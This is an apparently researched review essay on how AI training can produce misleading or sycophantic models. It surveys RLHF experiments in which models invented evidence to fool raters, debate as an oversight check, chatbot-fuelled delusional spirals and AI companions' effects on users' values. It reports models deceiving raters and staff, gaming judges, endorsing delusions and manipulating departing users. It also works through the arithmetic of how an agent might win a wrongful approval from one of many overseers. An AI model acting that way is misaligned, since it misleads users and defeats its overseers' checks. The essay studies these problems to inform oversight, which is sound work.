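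*AI Deception* (2025), a survey led by researchers at Peking University, lists different training faults that could produce rewarded error and goal-directed deception. Rewarded error comes from a misspecified reward, which reinforces something other than what the developers want. Goal-directed deception can come from a misgeneralised goal, which fits the reward during training but leads to unintended behaviour in new situations. The survey calls both deception because its definition does not require intent, but only goal-directed deception would qualify under a definition that does.

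The difference matters most when developers try to fix the problem. If raters learn to catch the false excuse about the testing tool, it stops earning reward, and further training should make it rarer. A model that lies to protect a goal could respond to the same raters by lying more convincingly, or by behaving well until the raters stop checking. The two problems can also combine, because a model that learned in training how to sound convincing could use that skill if it later had something to hide.

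Rewarded error is much easier to study than goal-directed deception. Researchers need questions with known answers and a record of what the raters approved. To establish deception, they also need to know what goal the model was pursuing, and the model may act differently if it recognises the test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. OpenAI reported in October and November 2026 that some of its models had misled its staff about the models' work, and the company could not fully explain why.

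### How training rewards a convincing mistake

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three things that people easily confuse: whether an answer is correct, which experts with unlimited time could establish; whether a human rater with only a few minutes approves of it; and how a reward model that imitates such raters scores it. Training usually uses only the reward model's score.

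Imagine a model that gets half of its questions right. Raters approve 90 per cent of its right answers and, because they are in a hurry, 40 per cent of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65.

During training the model tries many variations, and some of them back up an answer with an invented quotation. Raters approve 70 per cent of wrong answers that come with one. If the model adopts the habit, its approval rate becomes

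0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.80,

although it is still wrong half the time. To reach 80 per cent without the quotations, it would have to get 80 per cent of the questions right. Training strengthens whichever change raises the score, and on hard questions it is often easier to invent a quotation than to find the answer. Nothing in this process requires the model to know that it is fooling anyone.

### The 2024 experiment and its critics

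Wen and colleagues tested this on human raters, using small models that are now very out of date. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the story in front of them. In the other, ten students who could program in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it and write their own tests. The raters saw work from before and after training on human feedback without knowing which was which.

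For the story questions, the researchers tried one reward model they built for the task and another based on general human preferences. For programming, they rewarded solutions that passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly written a couple of simple tests.

| Task | Raters' verdicts that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after training |
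|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised the overall approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. The raters spent slightly longer on programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not putting in less effort. But those programs were harder to read, so the raters depended on their tests, and faulty programs often passed every test a rater wrote. On the story questions, the trained models were better at inventing evidence. One made up economic statistics, which a rater cited as the reason for agreeing.

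The researchers also tried a detector that looks for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when given a certain trigger, but it did little better than guessing on the models in this experiment. A tool that detects deliberately trained misbehaviour may therefore miss misbehaviour produced by ordinary rewards.

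A partial replication by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, has since cast doubt on the results for the story questions. They found that the original code cut the stories to about a tenth of their average length before giving them to the model in training. They estimate that this made 86 to 88 per cent of the questions impossible to answer from the remaining text. The reward model received none of the story. When the text needed to produce or check a correct answer is missing, training can teach a model little except how to sound right. Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent.

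Their evidence is also incomplete, because they reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human raters. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance. However, the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They argue that shortening long texts is common in training, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to read it. The programming result has held up better. The study's code truncated about 30 per cent of the problem descriptions, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws accounted for most of that result.

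The 2024 figures suggest that ordinary training can make models misleading when neither the model nor the rater can easily determine the truth, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens. Chandna and colleagues accept the general claim and note that training on feedback from ordinary users has already made models misleading in real products.

In a newer experiment, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*) had a weaker Gemini model grade the mathematics of a stronger one. As training went on, the grades rose, the share of correct answers fell, and the judge's comments became shorter and more superficial. The researchers could see that accuracy was falling only because they had the correct answers. Without them, the rising grades would have looked like progress. Because the judge was a model, the result supports the idea that training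 can reward wrong answers a judge accepts, but it doesn't show how easily people would accept them.

### Debate as a check

If raters miss errors because they lack time or knowledge, a second model could look for the errors. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two models answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

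One of their examples, with numbers added, shows why that might be so. Suppose a model claims that there are 80,000 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them, but the opponent can ask for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is false, at least one of the two counts must be false, and the opponent says which. They keep splitting the half with the false count, and after about 20 rounds the model is making a false claim about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

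The paper puts the general point in the language of complexity theory. Let H be the judge's verdict on a question q. A lone adviser can win if there is some argument x that makes the judge say yes:

∃x H(q, x).

With an opponent, the argument also has to survive every possible reply y:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y).

With more rounds and perfect debaters, a judge who can check only simple steps could settle extremely hard questions. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, because real debaters are imperfect and a human judge is not an algorithm. Their worries include judges who cling to their existing beliefs or can't follow the argument. They also consider that a misaligned model might talk the judge into something dangerous, and they hope that short statements and an opponent who exposes the attempt would make that harder.

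Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Human judges chose the right answer from two options 60 per cent of the time without help, 78 per cent after questioning a single adviser and 88 per cent after a debate. Model judges scored 48, 54 and 76 per cent under the same conditions. The single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, without the judge knowing when.

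The researchers then made the models more persuasive by having them draft up to 16 versions of an argument and use the most convincing one. Model judges reached more accurate verdicts when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate ones when a lone adviser was more persuasive. Greater persuasiveness therefore does not always harm oversight, and much depends on whether someone argues the other side.

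Khan's debaters, however, had the unusual advantage of a tool that marked which of their quotations really came from the story. Khan and colleagues admit that without it, a debater with the wrong answer could have made up a different story. The debaters also knew more than the judges but did not necessarily reason better. The researchers left open whether debate would work with models that try to deceive.

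More recent work has found narrower benefits. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic that earned reward by convincing the judge that a solution was wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy no longer fell. But they had to limit the length of the critic's replies, because without a limit it won almost every round by writing at length. They think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what the models can do. In one set of instructions, they told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned during training to attack them anyway because attacks earned the reward.

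*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge on programming and logic puzzles. In three of them, adding a critic cut the rate at which the judge approved wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. It made no difference in the other two, where the critics were no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge tended to summarise their objections without checking them.

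*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent on claims about unfamiliar science and technology. A single adviser made no significant difference. The judges were choosing between two statements, so random guessing would have averaged 50 per cent.

### Whether a convincing argument has to be true

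Debate protects an overseer only if true arguments tend to convince people more than false ones do. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised an early doubt about whether people could judge a debate accurately when the debaters were better than the judges at persuasion and deception.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this doubt with 369 people. Each participant read a debate between two models about who had committed a crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. Only 30 per cent of participants could say afterwards which side had used a trick, and those who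 could were less likely to have chosen that side. Participants were also right more often when the side with the true answer spoke first (63 per cent) than when it spoke second (41 per cent).

This is a serious problem for debate, but the effect is probably smaller in general than the study found, because the researchers kept only those manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one model judge. They also told the models to use the tricks, so we don't know how often training would produce them. They did not compare debate with having no opponent, so even if the tricks make debate less accurate, it could still be better than taking one model's word.

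Overseers also need the most help on questions where they are unsure, and truth may have no advantage on those questions. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that a model arguing with people who were unsure of an answer was as persuasive for the false side as for the true one. Falsehoods were less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. Truth also had a smaller advantage when the persuader was a model rather than a person. Nobody argued the other side in those conversations, so they are closer to Khan's lone adviser than to a debate, but an engineer who reads a model's report usually doesn't hear the other side either.

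### Why average persuasion is the wrong measure

Most persuasion experiments report the average shift in opinion, which can be badly misleading when the targets are overseers. Suppose an AI agent asks 20 engineers, one at a time, for access to a restricted system, and each rates the request from 0 to 100. If one engineer's rating rises from 20 to 90 and that engineer grants access, while the other 19 ratings don't change, the average shift is only 3.5 points. If all 20 ratings rise from 20 to 40 but every engineer still refuses, the average shift is 20 points.

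The figures that matter are how often an overseer wrongly approves a request and how many approvals the system needs. If each of the 20 engineers has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving, and any one of them can grant access, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64 per cent.

If two named engineers must both approve, the chance is

0.05² = 0.0025, or 0.25 per cent.

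The rule about who must approve makes a wrong approval about 250 times less likely in the second case, although the engineers are no more careful. These figures are for a single request, but an agent that made 1,000 unrelated bad requests under the two-person rule would have a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

Overseers' mistakes are probably not independent. Two approvers often read the same agent-written summary and have similar training and habits. The second may also check less carefully after seeing that the first has approved. Training an AI on human feedback will also tend to favor tricks that exploit mistakes people share, because a trick that fools most raters earns much more reward than one that fools one rater in 50.

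If each of two approvers errs with probability p and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both err is p² + ρp(1 − p). With p at 5 per cent and a modest correlation of 0.2, that is 1.2 per cent, nearly five times the figure for independent errors. If the two always make the same mistakes, it is 5 per cent and the second approver adds nothing. When any one of 20 people can approve, correlated errors reduce the risk instead. If all 20 err on the same requests, the chance that at least one errs falls from 64 per cent to 5 per cent, because an agent that fails with one engineer gains nothing by trying the rest.

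Some evidence suggests that raters make the same mistakes. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the error rate rose for 71 to 90 per cent of raters, depending on the task, so the trained models misled more than a few gullible people. Two raters' verdicts on the same program had a correlation of 0.63. That figure can't be used directly in the formula, because raters also agree when they are both right, and the correlation between their errors alone could be much lower.

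Adding reviewers can also make each of them less careful. Elasky and colleagues found that in the two pairings where debate failed, the judge checked the answer for itself far less often once a critic was present. Carro and colleagues found that when panels of similar judges discussed their verdicts, minority judges gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels. Human judges did best under weighted voting, at 65.3 per cent.

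Those judges were models or paid volunteers, and professional reviewers may behave differently. But a second approver will probably help more if she looks at different evidence and forms her own view before hearing the first approver's. If the first approver has read the agent's explanation of the failing test, the second could rerun the test on another tool.

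## Chatbots that agree too much and users whose beliefs drift

A hobbyist who spends three months discussing physics with a chatbot that praises his ideas becomes more confident in his theory. He never makes a specific decision that other people could check, as an engineer does when he accepts a misleading report. Nobody at the company that runs the chatbot has heard of the theory, and the chatbot would have praised a different one just as much.

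In belief drift, the chatbot restates the user's view in a stronger form, the user comes back with the stronger version, and the chatbot agrees with that too. Unlike a propaganda bot, which pushes everyone in the same direction, an agreeable chatbot has no view to promote and pushes people whichever way they already lean, so two users who disagree could end up further apart.

Drift is easy to miss when users move in opposite directions. Suppose one user rates a political statement at 60 out of 100 and another rates it at 40. After some months with an agreeable chatbot, the first rates it at 80 and the second at 20. The average is still 50, so a study that reported only the average shift would find no effect. Researchers therefore have to record which way each person leaned at the start.

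Much of this drift may be too mild for anyone to notice. The extreme form is a delusional spiral, also called "AI psychosis", in which long conversations with a chatbot leave someone dangerously confident of an outlandish belief. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Torres had no history of mental illness, but within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by chatbots, has documented almost 300 such cases.

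### How ratings reward agreement

Users click thumbs up moments after reading an answer, so their clicks can reflect the pleasure of being agreed with but not any harm to their beliefs, which may take months to appear. Training a model on these clicks tends to make it more agreeable, and might even teach it to single out the users who respond best to flattery.

The best-known example is the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI believes that a new signal based on users' clicks, along with other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, tried to reduce the flattery with new instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

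The update had done well in OpenAI's pre-release tests, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went with the users' reaction. Users will probably like a model that flatters them, so their approval was poor evidence that nothing was wrong. OpenAI later said it would treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release, and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback.

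The episode is fairly good evidence that user ratings can make a chatbot more agreeable, although OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It is much weaker evidence about belief drift, because the update was in use for only a few days and OpenAI's account includes no measurements of what users believed before and after.

### A mathematical model of a spiral

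Chandra and colleagues wanted to know whether agreement alone could cause a spiral, even in someone who reasons perfectly. They imagined a user who starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that vaccines are safe and a 50 per cent chance that they are dangerous. In the model, vaccines are safe. The user talks to a chatbot in rounds, each with four steps.

1. The user voices one of the two views, at random but in proportion to her belief. If she is 60 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she voices that view 60 per cent of the time.
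2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, which we can think of as the day's headlines about vaccines.
3. The chatbot tells her about one of them. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic chatbot makes whichever claim will most strengthen the view she has just voiced, even if it has to invent it.
4. The user revises her belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The next round then begins.

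The chatbot isn't told whether vaccines are safe and isn't programmed to convince her of either view. The researchers vary how often it replies sycophantically rather than impartially. They call a conversation a catastrophic spiral if the user becomes at least 99 per cent confident of the false view within 100 rounds.

Vaccines are safe, and each headline favours that view with probability 3/5 and the view that they are dangerous with probability 2/5. If vaccines were dangerous, those probabilities would be swapped. A headline that favours one view is therefore (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5 times as likely to appear if that view is right as if it is wrong, so it multiplies the odds on that view by 1.5. Two headlines that favour opposite views cancel out.

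Some of the paper's simulation results can be worked out by hand. The arithmetic below uses the paper's parameters but does not appear in the paper. Confidence of 99 per cent means odds of 99 to 1. Since 1.5¹¹ is about 86 and 1.5¹² is about 130, a user who starts at even odds needs 12 more misleading headlines than accurate ones to reach that confidence. With an impartial chatbot, only 40 per cent of headlines are misleading, and the chance that they ever outnumber the accurate ones by 12 is (0.4/0.6)¹², or about 0.8 per cent.

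Now suppose that the chatbot never lies but always picks whichever of its two true headlines suits the user better. When she voices the false view, it fails to find a supporting headline only if both favour the truth. The chance that it finds one is

1 − 0.6² = 0.64,

although only 40 per cent of headlines favour that view. When she voices the true view, she gets a misleading headline only if both are misleading, which has a probability of 0.4² = 0.16.

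At the start she voices each view half the time, so the chance of a misleading headline is 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.40, the same as with an impartial chatbot. The difference appears once a few misleading headlines have come up by chance, because she then voices the false view more often and the chatbot finds more evidence for it.

| Lead of misleading headlines over accurate ones | User's confidence in the false view | Chance that the next headline is misleading, selective chatbot | Same chance, impartial chatbot |
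|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 77% | 53% | 40% |
| 6 | 92% | 60% | 40% |
| 12 | 99% | 64% | 40% |

With a lead of three, the next headline is more likely than not to mislead her, even though most headlines still favour the truth. If the conversation went on indefinitely, she would have about a 15 per cent chance of reaching 99 per cent confidence in the false view, roughly 20 times the chance with an impartial chatbot. Otherwise she would become confident of the truth, and the chatbot's selection would speed that up too.

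### Truthful chatbots and warned users

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. A chatbot that could invent evidence caused more spirals than an impartial one even when only a tenth of its replies were sycophantic. When all its replies were sycophantic, half the simulated users spiralled. A chatbot that made things up at random also caused some spirals, but generally fewer, because its errors did not depend on the user's opinion.

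Forcing the chatbot to tell the truth reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them, because the chatbot could still pick the facts that would please the user. Developers put a lot of work into stopping chatbots from inventing facts, but this problem could remain even if that work succeeded completely.

The researchers also tried warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic. Warned users did not know how often it was sycophantic, and had to work this out from its replies while also learning about vaccines. They spiralled much less, but were still worse off than users of an impartial chatbot when between 10 and 50 per cent of the replies they received were sycophantic. Above 50 per cent, the flattery was so obvious that they soon began to discount what the chatbot told them.

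Warned users were more likely to be misled by a sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth than by one that could make things up, so combining the remedies worked less well than a warning alone. The researchers suspect that a biased choice of true facts is harder to recognise. Real users don't always act on their suspicions. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral.

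The unwarned user reasons correctly but falsely assumes that the chatbot picks its headlines at random. The researchers argue that if ideal reasoners can spiral, we should not be surprised when ordinary people do. But ordinary people have some protection that the model leaves out, such as a doctor, a newspaper or a sceptical sister. If the simulated user also saw one randomly chosen headline elsewhere for every one the truthful but selective chatbot gave her, then by the same arithmetic she would have to be about 92 per cent sure of the false view, rather than 71 per cent, before misleading headlines became more common than accurate ones. Withdrawing from other people may therefore help start a spiral as well as result from one.

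The model also leaves out much of what happens in real cases, such as users spending excessive time with the chatbot. It allows only two possible beliefs, whereas a user's private theory of physics can keep getting more elaborate. The simulations show that agreement can be enough to cause a spiral, but they can't show how many people this happens to.

### Experiments on advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied agreement about behaviour rather than facts. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged the poster to be at fault in every case. On average, the 11 AI models tested sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

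The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly gave them one of two versions of GPT-4o. They instructed one to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

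People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants read about somebody else's dispute and imagined being that person. In letters to the other party, 75 per cent of participants who received the critical response apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who received the agreeable one.

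Participants nevertheless preferred the agreeable replies, rating them 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the live conversations, they were also 13 per cent more willing to use the agreeable chatbot again. Labelling a reply as written by a person rather than an AI did not change its effect on their judgement. The agreeable chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain that effect.

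Because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, the difference between the groups is good evidence that the chatbots caused it, but it is less clear which one did. On average, participants rated how much they were in the right at about 5.2 after talking to the agreeable chatbot and 4.2 after talking to the critical one. If they would have rated themselves at 5.2 without any conversation, the agreeable chatbot changed nothing and the critical one made people doubt themselves. The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

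Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers then randomly assigned them to no chatbot, an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who talked to it moved away from their initial leanings, and the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations compared with the group that had no conversation. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect but still did not push people further apart than having no conversation. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82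 per cent had expected the ordinary chatbot to push people apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's information outweighed its flattery. That seems plausible. Someone who leans towards an investment has probably already thought of several reasons for it, so they may learn more from one good reason against it than from five new ones in favour. The selective chatbot in the mathematical model mentions only one piece of evidence at a time, so it never gives the user both sides in one reply.

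This is the most direct test so far of the prediction that chatbots push users further in the direction they already lean, and the result went against it. But the participants had only a short conversation about each decision, and few people have strong personal commitments about how to divide money in an experiment. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their leanings than others did. This is some evidence against a harmful build-up over time, but not strong evidence, because frequent users may differ from other people in many ways.

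Another experiment found the narrowing that the mathematical model predicts. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. An ordinary chatbot had the same effect as one told to supply examples that fitted the user's guess. Random examples of the true rule helped more because some contradicted what the user expected. A chatbot may therefore do more harm when it supplies examples of what the user already believes than when it discusses a decision and raises points on both sides.

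### What records of real conversations show

Experiments are usually too short to capture a spiral, so researchers have also studied real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They rated each conversation for "reality distortion potential", meaning that it could give the user false beliefs. The potential was severe, for example, when the chatbot confirmed a delusion. They found severe potential in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 severe cases.

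We can't calculate how many users are affected from the rate per conversation alone. If every conversation carried the same independent risk, someone who had one a day would have a 24 per cent chance of at least one severe case in a year. The true share of users affected is probably much lower, because the same few people are likely to account for many of the severe conversations.

The flagged conversations look much like the loop in the mathematical model. The most common problem was that the chatbot endorsed what the user already thought. It rarely made things up outright. Users asked for validation, received it and built on it, and the distortion usually grew as the conversation went on. In 0.048 per cent of all conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief, for example by acting on it.

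Agreement is also much more common on some subjects than others. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, found sycophantic behaviour in 9 per cent of conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. Users can seldom look up the right answer on either subject.

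Sharma and colleagues also examined over half a million conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs received a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief, perhaps because people who have been misled don't know it. This supports the idea that users give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, but we can't tell how the same users would have rated a more candid reply.

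High ratings also don't necessarily make the next model worse. The researchers took one of Anthropic's reward models, trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and tested it on 360 artificial prompts that invited bad answers. Selecting the replies it scored highest didn't make harmful replies much more or less common.

None of this shows that the chatbot caused the beliefs. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not follow a user over time or know what that user would have believed after a different reply. A person whose delusion was already growing would also make steadily wilder claims during a conversation.

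### The logs of 19 people

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers far fewer users but has much more material on each. The researchers obtained the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them through a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages. The researchers drew up 28 categories, such as whether a message endorsed a delusion, and had an AI model sort the messages. They checked a sample by hand and agreed with the model on about 78 per cent of it.

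The chatbots told users that they or their ideas had grand significance in 37.5 per cent of messages, and well over half of their messages were sycophantic in some way. The broader figure is harder to interpret because it counts restating what the user had said, which a good listener also does. About half the users had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light. All 19 users had expressed affection for the chatbot, so attachment may have had effects of its own.

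These logs are useful for studying what happens during a spiral. They can't show how common spirals are or whether flattery makes them more likely, because the researchers included only people with signs of delusion. To test the effect of flattery, the researchers would also need logs from similar people who received the same flattery and did not become deluded, and from others who received less of it.

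Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for stronger evidence of causation by studying the order of messages in the logs of 19 such users. They assumed that each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and that this effect fades. A statistical model in which the user and the chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot.

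The user's influence on the chatbot was stronger at first but faded quickly, and after about two turns the chatbot's influence on the user was larger. The largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so.

We would expect this pattern if chatbots help to sustain delusions, but it could have another cause. Suppose a user stops sleeping. He writes long, excited messages, the chatbot endorses them, and the next day he is more deluded because he still hasn't slept. The chatbot's endorsement would help predict his decline even if it had no effect on him. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. A controlled experiment could distinguish the two explanations, but deliberately feeding people's delusions would be unethical.

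### Whether people would find agreement anyway

People liked being agreed with long before chatbots existed. They read newspapers that share their politics, or complain about a husband to friends who never liked him. Someone who wants agreement will probably find it somewhere, so perhaps chatbots have changed only where people get it.

There is good evidence that many users want agreement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic chatbot. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

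Other users dislike sycophancy. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some ChatGPT users said that its validation had helped their mental health, while others found its feedback meaningless because it would support any position. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people considered the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This is consistent with the 54.6 per cent figure, because the ordinary chatbot was already quite agreeable, and chatbots may already flatter people about as much as most people like.

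But people who want agreement can still be affected by it. Participants in the conflict experiments did not choose their chatbot, and the agreeable one still left them surer of themselves than the critical one did. Unlike a friend who always takes your side, a chatbot never gets tired. You also know that a friend may be biased, but someone who asks a chatbot for an outside opinion may not realise that he is getting his own opinion back. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often called the agreeable chatbot "objective" or "fair".

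The objection is stronger for delusions. People with psychosis have long included radio and television in their delusions, though those technologies didn't cause the delusions. Contradicting a delusion often doesn't dispel it, so a franker chatbot might not have helped Torres. He had no history of mental illness, which makes the chatbot a more likely cause, but one case can't rule out other explanations, and his rising ketamine use makes this one particularly hard to interpret.

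Researchers could study milder drift in a long experiment without giving anyone extra flattery. A company could randomly give some users a less agreeable version of its chatbot for six months, and ask them and its other users the same questions about their beliefs at the beginning and end. OpenAI already compared versions on live users before releasing the GPT-4o update, but it measured how much they liked the chatbot rather than what they came to believe.

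## AI companions and what their users come to value

After a year of evenings with an AI companion that is always patient, a man may no longer think a friendship is worth having if it means giving up a Saturday to help a friend move house. He knows the companion is software, and he has no false beliefs about his friends.

The threat is that a lasting relationship with an AI changes what a person cares about, wants or expects from other people, even if his factual beliefs stay accurate. This is harder to study than belief drift because questions such as how much time to give a friend have no right answer to compare his views with.

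### What counts as a change of values

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) describes values as goals that apply across many situations and that people rank by importance. Most people value both success at work and loyalty to friends, so they differ mainly in which they put first when the two conflict. The study used a 57-item questionnaire covering 19 values. Some concern a person's own interests, such as achievement, and others concern relations with people, such as caring for them. A person's ranking usually takes years to change, although the values foremost in their mind can change from one situation to the next.

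Research on companions usually measures dependence or distress, not changes in what users value. Either can occur without a change in values. The man in the example might become unable to sleep without talking to his companion but wish he could stop, and he might care about his friends as much as ever, just as a smoker can value his health. He might be miserable if the company closed the service. He might also come to believe, wrongly, that his friends find him dull, without valuing them any less.

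Someone who uses an AI companion could come to value different things without becoming lonely or addicted. He might use it for 20 minutes a day, forget about it on holiday and feel cheerful, but care much less about his friends than he did a year ago. A questionnaire about loneliness or addiction would not detect this change.

### How a companion could change values

People tend to take advice about how to live from those they trust, and users who sign up for an AI companion as entertainment may come to trust and confide in it over months of conversation. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to fictional or custom-made characters, for about a year. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots at the end, the number who mentioned companionship when describing the relationship rose from 173 to 217. The people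 who had used the service most intensively at the start confided in it more a year later.

Users may also imitate a companion. People pick up each other's phrases in conversation, and sometimes the priorities that go with them. Rahman and colleagues had participants discuss a stranger's dilemma with a chatbot and then write the stranger some advice. The advice retained words and ideas from each participant's own conversation. If a companion responds to every quarrel with a friend by asking what the user needs, the user may start to consider his own needs before his friend's. But adopting a chatbot's priorities would be a much larger change than borrowing its words for one piece of advice.

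Users can also come to judge other people against the companion. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people, some of whom discussed personal matters with a flattering chatbot and others with a neutral one. Those with the flattering chatbot spent just as much time with other people, but rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and this accounted statistically for 41 per cent of the difference in satisfaction.

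That effect is small, and satisfaction isn't a value. You can enjoy an evening with your friends a little less and care about them just as much. But if companions were raising what people expect of each other, lower satisfaction would probably be one of the first signs. Some of the 16 young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a diary and interview study of people with AI partners, reported a stronger change, finding the limitations and demands of human partners harder to accept after having such an accommodating AI partner. These are the participants' own accounts, so they can't establish that the AI partner was the cause.

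Finally, companies often have a reason to keep users talking, because many companion apps earn more from advertisements, subscriptions or extra purchases when people use them for longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined what six popular apps do when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and say goodbye, 200 times for each app.

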